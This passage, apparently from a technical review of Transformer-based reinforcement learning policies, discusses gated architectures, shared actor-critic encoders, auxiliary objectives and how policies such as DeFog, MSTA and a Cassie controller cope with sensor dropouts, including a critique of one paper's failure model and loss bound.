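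The output gate is a simpler design that scales y and leaves x unchanged. An input gate, which scales x instead, scored 51. If its weights start near zero, each gate halves x, so almost none of the original vector remains after 24 gates. The input gate's poor score is further evidence that the direct path matters. Two other designs scored 91 and 101 and were more sensitive to the training settings.

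Gates may matter more for reliability than for the final score. Four of the 25 ungated runs diverged, while none of the runs with GRU-type gates did. If both designs were equally prone to diverging, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in nine, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Avoiding divergence also doesn't guarantee learning, since the standard Transformer never diverged but learned almost nothing on DMLab-30.

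### Sharing an encoder between actor and critic

Small policies with short windows raise different problems. Kachaev and colleagues mostly used a single transformer layer with normalisation on the input side, no gates and a window of 10 steps. They asked whether the actor and critic can share this encoder, which would save parameters and computation.

In simulated robot tasks where the current observation is sufficient, TD3 trained stably when the actor and critic had separate encoders. When both the actor's and the critic's gradients updated a shared encoder, the gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. Blocking the critic's gradients from the shared encoder fixed this, and the policy then did about as well as with separate encoders.

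Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting objectives. The actor needs features that help it choose actions with high estimated values, while the critic needs features that reduce its prediction error, so an update that helps one can harm the other. The total loss can hide this conflict, which is one reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends monitoring the actor loss, critic loss and gradient sizes separately.

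The same instability appeared in ordinary feed-forward networks, so attention isn't the cause. It may also affect PPO less. GTrXL shares its encoder between the actor and critic and trains well with an on-policy algorithm. PPO implementations also commonly cap the size of each gradient. Kachaev and colleagues list such a cap for PPO but not for TD3, and it is unclear whether one would have prevented the collapse. For off-policy training, separate encoders or blocked critic gradients are safer.

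### Training on the first steps of an episode

A policy that chooses its action from the last token also needs training examples for the start of an episode. Suppose the context length is 10 and training uses only full windows from within one episode. The earliest window covers steps 1 to 10 and trains the policy to act at step 10. Steps 1 to 9 appear only as history, so the policy is never trained to act at those steps.

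The first nine steps are less than 1% of a 1,000-step episode, but the agent has to get through them every time, and a robot that stumbles at step 5 may never reach step 10. The number of untrained steps also grows with the context length. With a context length of 50, the first 49 steps would go untrained, which is almost a second for a robot with 50 control steps per second.

Kachaev and colleagues fixed this by letting windows cross the boundary between episodes. The training window for step 3 contains the last seven steps of the previous episode and the first three of the new one. They tried keeping the old steps, replacing them with zeros, and replacing them with the first observation of the new episode. In a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, all three improved learning over windows confined to one episode. Their account of how well zeros performed is inconsistent. They used the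 repeated first observation in their main robot-arm experiments.

Without the repair, the arm still performed poorly after its window filled at step 10, probably because bad early actions had put it in positions that good behaviour would have avoided. Padding masks can also solve this problem, provided that the training data include partly filled windows. The policy needs to train on the same kinds of window that it will receive when it runs.

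These findings, like the comparison of token contents, rest on only three to six runs per agent. The collapse with a shared encoder and the missing early examples are more convincing than the finer rankings, such as which filler works best, because they are large effects with plausible mechanisms.

### Auxiliary objectives

Another way to cope with a weak reward signal is to train the encoder on a second task, called an auxiliary objective. This adds a prediction error to the loss and a prediction head to the network, which is needed only in training. Earlier work used prediction targets such as changes in the image, the depth of a scene or the next state.

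Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to describe its own situation. Their agent uses a Transformer-XL with one or three layers and learns with PPO in small grid worlds. It sees only a 5 × 5 area in front of it, doesn't know the goal or the rules, and receives a single reward at the end if it succeeds. At every step, an extra head predicts a description of the agent's position, the goal, the current subgoal, whether the last action made progress, and what the agent is carrying. The full loss is

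L = L(PPO) + λ × L(description)

where L(description) is the average of −log p over the words of the description, and p is the probability that the head gave to the correct word. To minimise this loss for the agent's position, the network has to output the probability of each position given the history, which is part of the belief. The encoder thus gets a detailed training signal at every step, even in an episode that earns no reward.

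Nasir and colleagues compared agents with and without the extra head on 60 tasks, with ten runs per configuration. Both agents solved the easiest tasks. The extra head improved performance on all 15 medium-difficulty tasks and about 40% of the hard ones, but neither agent solved the hardest. The content of the description also mattered: in one medium-difficulty task, predicting only the goal and subgoal gave poor results, while predicting only the position and the effect of the last action worked well.

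The extra head also kept the encoder's features varied. A feature vector of 128 numbers may vary in only a few independent directions, which leaves the actor little information for choosing actions. The effective rank, which estimates the number of directions in use, collapsed in the agent trained on reward alone but not in the one with the extra head. However, agents that learn to complete a task also tend to develop more varied features, so the higher rank may be partly a result of success.

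The labels for the description come from the simulator's internal state, which is available when training takes place in simulation. For a policy with failing sensors, the true value of a lost reading would be an obvious target. However, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained GRU agents with PPO and found that an auxiliary objective of predicting the true hidden state added almost nothing on simple tasks, because reward alone had already taught the agents to track it. It did help on complex tasks and with a weaker training algorithm.

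The same work shows how easily a gain can be credited to the wrong cause. In one task, agents that received an extra signal revealing the hidden state 10% of the time, and also learned to predict that signal, earned a reward of 0.93. Agents that received the signal without learning to predict it earned 0.90. The prediction objective made more difference under unfamiliar conditions, where it raised the average reward from 0.61 to 0.80, although results varied considerably across the five runs.

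### Are gates still necessary?

Small policies apparently don't need gates. On robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, the ungated agent of Kachaev and colleagues beat the gated GTrXL in most cases, and GTrXL did poorly on fully observable tasks. A six-layer ungated version with 5 million parameters also trained better than a feed-forward network of similar size on two tasks. Nasir and colleagues list no gates among their settings either. None of these experiments removes the gates from GTrXL and keeps everything else the same, so they show that small models can do without gates, but not that gates are harmful.

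The case for gates is stronger in deep models, though the evidence there is still mainly the 12-layer experiments of 2019. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still describes Transformers as often unstable in reinforcement learning, particularly early in training. One remedy it discusses is T-Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights that removes the need for layer normalisation and for varying the learning rate during that phase.

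Gates can do more than stabilise training. *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) places them after attention in robot policies that learn by imitation, to filter out irrelevant history. In recurrent networks, gates help an agent replace outdated information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that LSTMs and GRUs did much better than an ungated recurrent network on tasks that require this.

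## How well do Transformer policies hold up when sensors drop out?

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues switched the sensors of simulated robots off and on at random, and compared their small Transformer policy with six other networks. The Transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. But nearly all the dropouts lasted a single step, so the results give little information about how well the policy would perform if a sensor stayed off.

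The work appeared at *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*, a 2026 ICLR workshop on monitoring machine learning models when their data change. The workshop invited exploratory research and work in progress in its *call for papers*, which may be why the experiment lacks some controls that a longer study would include.

### Two layers of failure

Sensors often fail together, for example because they share a cable. The failure model therefore assigns each sensor to a group, and both the sensor and its group switch between working and failed. A reading reaches the policy only if both are working.

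Each switch is a two-state Markov chain, so its next status depends only on its current one. A working group fails at the next step with probability 0.55, and a failed group recovers with probability 0.90. For an individual sensor, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.90.

These four numbers determine how often readings go missing and for how long. In the long run, a group must fail as often as it recovers. If *a* is the share of time it works, then 0.55 × *a* = 0.90 × (1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.90 / 1.45 = 0.621. The same calculation for a sensor gives 0.90 / 0.91 = 0.989. Multiplying the two gives the share of readings that arrive.

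| | Share of time working | Average outage | Correlation between successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 62.1% | 1.11 steps | −0.45 |
| Individual sensor | 98.9% | 1.11 steps | 0.09 |
| Reading (needs both) | 61.4% | 1.13 steps | −0.44 |

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues call this condition 60% partial observability, where 60% refers to the share of readings that arrive. About 39% are missing. Group failures account for 98% of those, so individual sensor failures add very few.

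A group's outage lasts 1 / 0.90 = 1.11 steps on average, because it has a 90% chance of ending at each step. The calculation for a single reading must also include cases where one layer fails just as the other recovers. A reading that is present remains so at the next step with probability 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.446, so outages begin at 0.614 × 0.554 = 34% of steps. The reading is missing at 38.6% of steps, and dividing this by 34% gives an average outage of 1.13 steps. About 89% of outages last one step, 10% last two, and fewer than 2% last longer.

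### Are these failures persistent?

The paper describes its subject as "temporally persistent sensor failures", but its stated probabilities produce the opposite. A working sensor group has a 55% chance of being down at the next step, while a group that is already down has only a 10% chance. The correlation between a group's status at one step and the next is therefore 1 − 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.45, whereas persistent failures would give a positive correlation.

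If each reading were instead lost independently, with the same 39% probability, outages would last 1.63 steps on average, even though one loss would not make the next more likely. The outages in the experiment are shorter.

It would be easy to keep the same availability and make the failures last. With a recovery probability of 0.05 and a failure probability of about 0.031, a sensor would still work 61% of the time, but its average outage would last 20 steps and the correlation would be 0.92. The robot would lose the same number of readings and face a much harder problem. (A later section takes up longer outages.)

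The gaps are tiny in physical time. The standard HalfCheetah and Ant robots have 20 control steps per second, so their average outage lasts about 57 milliseconds. The standard Hopper and Walker2d robots have 125 steps per second, so theirs lasts about 9 milliseconds.

### How much history do the gaps require?

When a sensor's reading is missing, the same sensor delivered one at the previous step in 88% of cases, within the last two steps in 98%, and within the last three in 99.7%. A window of four steps, including the current one, therefore nearly always contains a reading from every sensor.

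According to *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for the simulation library EnvPool, Hopper's observation contains 5 positions and 6 velocities, HalfCheetah's contains 8 and 9, and Ant's contains 13 and 14. Unlike the cart's observations, these robots' observations include velocity, so a complete observation from the previous step gives a good estimate of every current position.

When a position sensor drops out, even repeating its last reading would often be accurate enough. A cart moving at 2 m/s with Hopper's control rate would travel only 1.6 cm during one missed step. Repeating the last reading works less well for velocities, because a joint's speed can change abruptly when a foot hits the ground.

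The Transformer trained on 16-step segments, about four times as long as the gaps require. The paper doesn't state how many steps the Transformer receives at evaluation, so that window could have been longer.

### Seven networks on four robots

Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant are robots simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. They earn reward mostly for moving forward. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. For every robot except HalfCheetah, it ends early if the robot falls or leaves a permitted range of postures.

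The baseline without memory is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that receives only the current observation. The other six encoders use history in different ways. All seven have a width of 128.

| Agent | How it uses the history | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Not at all | not given |
| GRU | Gated hidden state | 4 |
| LRU | Linear hidden state | 4 |
| LinOSS | Linear hidden state whose entries come in pairs and behave like oscillators | 4 |
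| GTrXL | Attention over the present and 8 stored steps, with gates | 2 |
| UniTS | Attention over time for each sensor separately, then across sensors | 2 |
| Transformer | Attention over whole observations in a window | 2 |

LinOSS is a state space model. UniTS was originally a Transformer for many kinds of time series, such as forecasting and classification data.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for one million steps, using the same settings. These are the defaults for a memoryless network on such tasks in CleanRL, an open-source collection of reinforcement learning programs, so if they favour any agent, it is probably the MLP. They may also suit some of the sequence models much better than others, and stopping at one million steps puts networks that learn slowly at a disadvantage. GTrXL's original experiments ran for 10 billion steps, though on much harder tasks.

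The implementation includes some of the measures that recurrent agents need. Their hidden state resets when an episode ends, so it carries no information into the next one. In training, the network first processes a few steps without learning from them, which brings the hidden state up to date with the latest weights before PPO computes its loss.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained each agent eight times per condition, using a different random seed each time. They pooled the returns of 100 evaluation episodes across the seeds and used bootstrap resampling to put a 95% confidence interval around the median. The training curves cover both full observation and dropout, so the agents evaluated under dropout had apparently trained with the same failure probabilities. Robustness here means coping with a kind of failure seen in training, rather than with a sensor that starts failing after deployment.

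### Returns with and without dropout

With all sensors working, the MLP often had the highest return. Each observation already contains almost everything relevant, so a sequence model gains little from history and is harder to train. The exception was HalfCheetah, where the Transformer did best and the GRU and LRU were also competitive.

Every agent did worse when sensors dropped out. The MLP lost the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. Both robots fall easily, and a fall ends the episode, so one bad action can lose all later reward. The Transformer had the highest median return on every task, and its returns varied relatively little. Ant remained difficult, and most of the sequence models gained little from memory on it.

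The paper reports returns only in plots, so it gives no number for the size of the Transformer's lead. But the Transformer came first on all four tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. If all seven agents were equally good and the tasks were independent, the same agent would come first on all four in about 1 experiment in 343.

The confidence intervals deserve less weight. A hundred episodes from the same trained network measure that network's performance, but they represent only one training run. If the resampling treats pooled episodes as independent, the intervals will be too narrow, because only eight networks are available to estimate the variation between training runs.

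The other sequence models did surprisingly badly. The GRU, LRU, LinOSS and GTrXL beat the MLP under dropout in only a few settings, and only by a small margin. More often, they had a larger share of very low returns than the MLP did. The MLP could lose the most return under dropout and still keep up because it usually started from a higher one. UniTS did poorly in both conditions. The paper concludes that sequence models in general make policies substantially more robust, but its results support this only for the plain Transformer.

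### Why did the Transformer win?

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that recurrent networks rely on regular input. A missing reading disturbs the hidden state, and the disturbance carries over to later steps. Attention can instead draw directly on whichever past observations are available.

This is plausible, and the hand-built attention head described earlier does that. But the experiment compares only returns, and several of its results don't fit the explanation well.

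GTrXL performs poorly even though it can attend directly to the past eight steps and 99.7% of missing readings have an earlier reading within the previous three. Direct access to old observations therefore does not seem to be enough. GTrXL differs from the plain Transformer in its gates and in its stored vectors, which receive no gradient, so the problem may lie in training.

UniTS poses the same problem. It attends over time for each sensor separately, which should make it particularly easy to skip a missing reading, yet it did poorly. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that it combines information from different sensors too late. They may well be right, since UniTS also did poorly with every sensor working. If so, how a network combines sensors can matter more than its ability to skip gaps.

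The plain Transformer can't skip missing readings as cleanly, because each of its tokens contains all the sensors at one step. If one group of sensors is down and another is working, ignoring the token would also discard the good readings. Different attention heads have to retrieve readings from different groups, and this Transformer has only two heads in each of its two layers.

A recurrent network should also be able to handle a one-step gap, because a GRU's update gate only has to keep the old estimate when the failure flag is on. The GRU seldom beat a network with no memory, which suggests that it hadn't learned to use its memory. Some other comparisons, described in a later section, favour recurrent networks.

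Some of the settings are possible causes. At the start of training, each channel of the LRU retains between 90% and 99.9% of its content from step to step, so even the fastest-decaying channel blends roughly the last ten steps. This suits long memory but makes it awkward to recall just the previous reading. The recurrent networks were also twice as deep as the Transformer, which can make them slower to train.

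The agents also differed in their use of dropout, a regularisation method that randomly zeroes parts of a network during training. The Transformer and UniTS used it at a rate of 10%, while the recurrent agents and GTrXL did not use it. Training with missing internal features might help a network cope with missing inputs. Dropout can't fully explain the results, given how UniTS performed, but an experiment that gave every agent the same rate would show whether it contributed.

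### The missing controls

The simplest control would be an MLP that receives each sensor's last available value, along with the failure flags. All the agents in the experiment receive a zero for a missing reading, which causes an artificial jump. Holding the last value would remove most of that jump and, with gaps this short, might also remove most of the MLP's disadvantage.

Outside robotics, repeating the last reading has worked very well on random losses. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* tested networks that predict how the hot gas in fusion reactors behaves. Random sensor dropout raised an LSTM's error by 57%, and this repair cut the increase to about zero. It helped little when the end of the input window was corrupted. The LSTM's alarm then detected none of the impending disruptions, but filling the gaps with the sensor's mean restored detection to 100%.

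A controller may respond differently, because its errors change what it observes next. In the flow reconstruction experiments described earlier, Pasqual and colleagues also found that mask-aware Transformers beat repeating the last value, so repeating it may not match the Transformer here either. But without that comparison, the results can't separate the benefit of attention from the harm of filling gaps with zeros.

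Frame stacking is a second control that needs little compute. It joins the last few observations into one input for an ordinary feed-forward network. For Hopper, four steps of readings and flags would make 4 × 22 = 88 numbers. For 99.7% of missing readings, the network would have a recent reading from the same sensor, without using attention or a hidden state.

*Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a study of decision problems with missing observations, uses frame stacking for exactly this purpose. Its PPO baseline receives the last n observations and actions, with a symbol for missing values in the empty slots at the start of an episode. The number of frames is

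n = ⌈ log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ ⌉

where ε is a small tolerance. After n steps, all later rewards together contribute at most ε to the discounted return, if no reward is larger than 1. On two of its problems this rule gives 148 frames. The sensor gaps in the robot experiment would need far fewer.

Varying the window length would be just as useful. If a Transformer with a window of two steps did as well as one with 16, it would be filling gaps from the previous reading. If its return kept rising as the window grew, it would have to be getting something else from the history, such as a better estimate of velocities during a collision. Adding past actions to the Transformer's tokens, which leave them out, would also be worth testing.

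### A bound on the loss

The paper also contains a theorem about how much reward a policy can lose when readings go missing. It compares a policy's action choice with the full observation h to its choice with the masked observation, in which zeros replace the missing readings. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the fully informed policy. The loss at step t, Δₜ, is the difference between the average Q of the two choices. The theorem bounds the discounted sum of these losses:

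D = Σₜ γᵗ |Δₜ|

If the signed losses are summed along a run of the masked policy, the expected sum equals the drop in expected return. D uses absolute values, which make it at least as large as the signed sum, so the bound may overestimate the drop.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Every reading has a limited size.
- The policy is smooth. If the readings change by a total of x, the distribution of actions moves by at most K × x. The measure of movement is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to shift to turn one distribution into the other.
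- Q is smooth in the action, and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the action.
- The robot and its sensors together form a process that forgets its starting point, with a mixing time τ.
- The process has settled into its long-run behaviour, and whether a sensor is working is independent of what it would measure.

Let aᵢ be the share of time that sensor i works, h̄ᵢ the average size of its readings, and C the largest possible loss at one step. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

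D ≤ K L / (1 − γ) × Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) h̄ᵢ + min( C / (1 − γ), U )

where U = C √( 2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²) ) + (4/3) C τ ln(2/δ).

The left-hand term limits the average loss. The term with the minimum allows for an unlucky run.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with a single step. Replacing a missing reading with zero changes the input by the size of that reading. The policy's smoothness limits how far the actions can move, and the smoothness of Q limits how much value this can cost. The loss is therefore at most

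|Δₜ| ≤ K L × (sum of the sizes of the missing readings)

For example, if K is 0.5, L is 2 and the only missing reading has a size of 1.5, the loss is at most 1.5.

To get the average of D, the proof uses the independence of failures and readings. Sensor i is missing for a share 1 − aᵢ of the time, so it contributes K L (1 − aᵢ) h̄ᵢ per step on average. Summing the discount factors over an endless run multiplies this by 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. (An intermediate line in the paper has this factor once too often, but the result is correct.)

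The proof next bounds how far D can rise above its average. The losses at neighbouring steps depend on each other, so the proof needs a Bernstein inequality for Markov chains, which bounds the probability that a sum of dependent quantities is far from its mean. The loss at step t has weight γᵗ, and the squared weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ²), about 50. Setting the allowed probability to δ/2 and solving for the deviation gives U.

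Finally, no single loss exceeds C, so D can never exceed C / (1 − γ). This supplies the other entry in the minimum.

### When is the bound informative?

With γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, U is 24C for a mixing time of one step and 58C for four. It reaches the cap of 100C at 8.75 steps. For longer mixing times, the deviation term adds no information beyond the limit of C on each loss.

The full bound becomes useless sooner because it also includes the average loss. If every sensor works 61% of the time and the readings average half their maximum size, the first term is about 19C, and the total passes 100C at a mixing time between six and seven steps.

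The sensors alone would easily satisfy this, because whether or not a group is working now, its chance of working two steps later is within 0.13 of the long-run value. But the mixing time also covers the robot. Nine steps in Hopper last 72 milliseconds, and a robot in the middle of a jump is usually still in the same jump after that time, so the real mixing time is almost certainly too long for the deviation term to help.

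The constants are also a problem. The paper attributes its Bernstein inequality to Paulin (2012), *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*. Paulin defines the mixing time as the number of steps until the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value, from every starting state. His Bernstein inequality for general chains assumes the chain has already reached its long-run distribution, and it has larger constants. When the inequality is written in terms of the mixing time, the constant corresponding to 4/3 is at least 40. With this constant, the deviation exceeds the cap even at a mixing time of one step.

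A different theorem by Paulin gives a better replacement. It extends McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function that changes only a little when one of its inputs changes, and it doesn't require a settled process. For D, it gives a deviation of

C √( 9τ ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − γ²)) )

This reaches the cap at about 15 steps. The theorem's general form therefore still holds, but the bound is still uninformative for a process that mixes as slowly as a walking robot.

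The independence assumption also fits poorly with failures that last. A missing reading changes the robot's action and therefore its next state. If a failure is correlated with the previous one, it is also related to the state that the previous failure helped produce. Failures would be exactly independent of the state only if the robot's motion didn't depend on them or if each failure were independent of earlier ones.

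### Does the theorem show that history helps?

The policy in the theorem receives only the current masked observation, so the result doesn't explain why a Transformer should beat an MLP. The bound on the average loss depends on how often each sensor is missing, but not on how long the outages last. With 61% availability, the bound is the same for outages of one step and of 20 steps, although these are very different problems for a policy with memory.

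If a policy replaced the zeros with estimates from the history and treated them as real readings, the same smoothness assumptions would bound its loss by K L times the error of the estimate. In the earlier example of the cart at 2 m, where one unit of input stands for 0.5 m, a zero changes the input by 2.0. Repeating a reading that is 10 cm out of date changes it by 0.2, and an extrapolation with an error of 1 cm changes it by 0.02. The bound on the loss would therefore be 10 times smaller with the repeated reading and 100 times smaller with the extrapolation.

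Connecting the theorem to the experiment would require knowing how accurately a trained encoder estimates the missing readings. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues instead report returns, and compare only full observation with one failure setting, but they consider their experiments a confirmation of the theory. Testing the theorem would require estimating K, L and τ, and varying sensor availability and outage length separately.

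## Does the robustness extend to long outages and real robots?

Transformer policies can handle outages much longer than the one-step gaps that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested, provided they have trained on similar outages. In simulation, some keep running when 90% of their observations are missing. The evidence from real robots is more limited. A two-legged robot walked with four failed joint sensors, but it had trained on those failures, and its encoder hardly used attention.

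### Losing whole frames

When a radio link fails, a policy that controls a robot remotely loses every sensor at once. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeFog, a policy built for this situation. DeFog extends the Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. For each time step, the network receives the observation, the action and the return still needed to reach a chosen target. It is trained with supervised learning to predict the recorded action.

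DeFog hides 50% to 90% of the recorded observations during training and fills each gap with the last observation before it. The actions stay visible, because an agent always has a record of its own actions. Hiding the actions too made performance worse, as did filling the gaps with zeros or a learned placeholder. The result with zeros suggests that the zeros in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiment may also have lowered their agents' return.

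A repeated observation becomes less accurate with every step, so the network needs to know its age. DeFog therefore adds a learned vector for the time since the last observation:

token = φ(ŝ) + ψ(k)

Here ŝ is the last observation received, φ turns it into a vector, k is its age in steps, and ψ(k) is the learned vector for that age. Hu and colleagues also tried giving the network only the time stamp of the old observation, from which it could compute k by subtraction. Performance fell on all nine datasets, and by a wide margin on four.

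After the main training, they froze the Transformer and trained only ψ and the layers that predict the action, for a fifth as many steps.

### How long were the outages?

Hu and colleagues tested DeFog on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, dropping each frame independently. When DeFog was trained on recordings from an expert policy, its return on Walker2d barely fell at a drop rate of 80%, whereas the ordinary Decision Transformer's return was close to zero once the rate passed 67%. Training with so many gaps did not lower DeFog's return when every frame arrived. On HalfCheetah with expert recordings, however, a method designed for random delays did better than DeFog at drop rates above 50%, partly because it had trained directly in the simulator.

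At a drop rate of 90%, outages last 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 steps on average, about nine times as long as in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiment. Ten steps take half a second in HalfCheetah but only 80 milliseconds in Hopper and Walker2d.

The length of the training outages seems to matter more than the share of frames lost. In one variant, Hu and colleagues dropped frames in bursts, where the probability of losing the next frame was 0.2 after a received frame and 0.9 after a lost one. This removes 67% of frames in outages that average 10 steps. The agents performed much like those trained with independent losses of 90%, which produce the same average outage.

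In the most extreme demonstration, the simulated cheetah received only the first observation of the episode and ran smoothly for more than 24 frames, or about 1.2 seconds if each frame is one control step. The model was trained with a context of 20 steps, but repeating the first observation kept it available beyond that. This was a single illustrated run, and HalfCheetah is a forgiving test because episodes don't end when the cheetah falls.

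### Adding online training

DeFog can learn only from the behaviour in its recordings. *OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue learning from 1,500 new episodes of its own. These episodes contain no lost frames, and the program hides frames afterwards, when it samples the episodes for training. This is easy in a simulator but doesn't help a robot whose only link is unreliable.

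Yotsufuji and colleagues used the same three simulated robots, with five training runs per method and drop rates from 0 to 90%. They report returns only as curves. As the drop rate rose, returns fell sharply for the Online Decision Transformer, which has the same online stage but no protection against lost frames, and gradually for OnDeFog. OnDeFog did slightly worse than the Online Decision Transformer in some cases where few frames were lost.

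When the recordings contained a lot of poor behaviour, OnDeFog matched or beat DeFog on Hopper and Walker2d but did worse on HalfCheetah. With better recordings, it was generally slightly worse on every robot except Hopper. Online training therefore helps mainly when the recordings are poor and the agent can find better behaviour by exploring.

Removing DeFog's techniques one at a time showed that hiding frames in training was essential. Without it, performance fell as the drop rate rose, even though the network still received the age of each observation. Removing that age seriously reduced performance on two of the six datasets at drop rates around 50%. The extra stage with a frozen Transformer made little difference, although Hu and colleagues had found that it matched or improved performance on all nine of their datasets.

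### One token per sensor reading

When only some sensors fail, a Transformer with one token per time step can't skip only their readings. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents MSTA, a method for four-legged robots that gives every reading its own token.

MSTA sorts each number into one of 256 bins and looks up a learned vector for that bin. It then adds vectors that identify the sensor type, channel and time step to form a token. If a reading is missing, the program omits its token. The network needs no placeholder because the remaining tokens still include their identifying vectors. One extra learned token gathers information from the rest, and a small network turns it into an action.

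Giving each number its own token makes the sequence much longer. The robot has 49 numbers per step, including the user's commands and its own previous action, so a context length of 15 steps gives 735 tokens. Each attention head computes about 540,000 scores, compared with 225 for one token per step. Hiding half the tokens during training prepares the network for failures and also cuts the number of scores to about a quarter, so training takes less compute.

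Liu and colleagues trained a teacher policy with PPO, giving it information that only the simulator has, such as the exact shape of the ground. MSTA then learned to imitate the teacher, first from recordings of the teacher's walks with 75% of tokens hidden, and then from its own walks with 50% hidden. The table gives the average total reward over five kinds of terrain, scaled so that the teacher scores 1.

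| Policy | All readings | 25% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GRU in place of the Transformer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Transformer with one token per step and learned placeholders | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| MSTA with learned placeholders | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

MSTA's reward fell most on stairs going up, from 0.95 to 0.87 with half the readings missing. The placeholder version did worst with complete observations, probably because it had rarely or never trained on windows without placeholders. Leaving out the tokens for missing readings avoids this problem.

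These random losses are mostly short. If each reading has a 50% chance of being missing, gaps average two steps, and the chance that a channel has no reading in the whole window is 1 in 32,768. Liu and colleagues also removed entire sensor types, which is closer to a permanent failure. MSTA compensated well for missing joint velocities, foot contacts, body rotation rates or previous actions, but did worse without joint positions or the direction of gravity. It also tolerated several failed joint encoders before its performance dropped sharply. Encoder failures are harder to handle because each one removes both a position and a velocity.

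*Self-attention policy architectures for reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Du Plessis, 2025) applies a similar idea to problems such as controlling a manufacturing plant, where signals may arrive late or not at all. Its policies attend only to the available signals, and the thesis reports that they were robust on several benchmark tasks. The thesis also introduces a form of attention that selects the most relevant signals, which makes it easier to tell which signals the agent is using.

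### Dropping whole sensors during training

In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) trained policies with entire sensors missing, a technique called modality dropout. For each training batch, the program picks a random subset of the sensors and drops each sensor in it with a fixed probability, always leaving at least one sensor available. Camera images enter a Transformer as separate tokens, so the program can omit them.

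Giving each body sensor its own token made reinforcement learning highly unstable. Peri and colleagues instead combined all the body readings and their failure flags into one input for a small feed-forward network. MSTA may have avoided this instability because it learned by imitating a teacher. Liu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning their model with PPO worked less well than further imitation learning.

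Peri and colleagues ran the physical test on Cassie, a two-legged robot, with two trials per condition. They disabled up to four sensors at its shin and tarsus joints, which have no motors of their own. Under the ordinary policy, the robot fell when a shin sensor failed. When a tarsus sensor failed, it could still walk but took 12 to 13 seconds to cover 2.4 m, compared with 8 seconds when all sensors worked.

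The policy trained with modality dropout stayed upright in every condition, including with all four sensors disabled. In that condition, Cassie covered the distance in 7.7 seconds instead of the 9.7 seconds expected at the commanded speed, so it was walking about 27% too fast. The ordinary policy also walked too fast with all sensors working, so the sensor failures may not be the cause.

This is good evidence that training can prepare a real robot for permanent sensor loss, but we can learn little from it about attention. All of Cassie's body readings enter the Transformer as a single token, alongside a learned token that collects the result, so attention cannot compare separate sensors or time steps.

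### Continuing a plan

A policy can also get through an outage by finishing what it had already planned. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transformer that predicts nearly the whole sequence of actions from the first observation. When a new observation arrives, the network recalculates how probable each remaining part of the plan is and replaces the least probable 70%. If no observation arrives, the robot continues with its existing plan.

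The policy learned from ten demonstrations per task, without any missing observations. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on ten difficult simulated manipulation tasks.

| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plan with revisions, all observations | 56% |
| Plan with revisions, drop probability 0.35 | 52% |
| Plan with revisions, drop probability 0.70 | 51% |
| Plan from the first observation, no revisions | 34% |
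| Short-horizon version, all observations | 49% |
| Short-horizon version, drop probability 0.35 | 21% |

The unrevised plan is a useful control because it shows how far a robot can get without further observations. Occasional revisions recovered most of the difference between 34% and 56%. The severity of the outages is less clear, because the paper describes the drop probability as applying to each control cycle in one place and to each whole attempt in another.

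The comparison is unfair to the short-horizon version in one respect. Zhuang and colleagues made it hold still whenever an observation was missing, instead of letting it finish the short sequence of actions it had already produced. Some of its losses may come from this rule.

Plans also become outdated when targets or obstacles move. In five tasks with such movement and no missing observations, the unrevised plan succeeded 10% of the time and the revised plan 44%. A long outage would leave both versions with an outdated plan.

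### What produces the robustness?

These policies may keep working through an outage by inferring the missing state from history, by relying on what they learned from similar failures, or by continuing a plan. Hu and colleagues' comparisons come closest to separating the effects of history and training. The ordinary Decision Transformer, which had a history but was not trained with gaps, failed at high drop rates. TD3+BC, an offline method without memory, performed far worse than DeFog even after training with half the frames hidden. That training helped slightly on Hopper and Walker2d but made performance collapse on HalfCheetah.

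DeFog had both and did well, so the two probably work best together. But the comparison with TD3+BC isn't clean, because TD3+BC also uses a different learning algorithm and didn't receive the age of its last observation. *RoboDreamer* is better controlled, comparing several kinds of network with matched histories and training. It attributes a substantial part of the improvement to training with masked observations, but its masks last at most 0.1 seconds.

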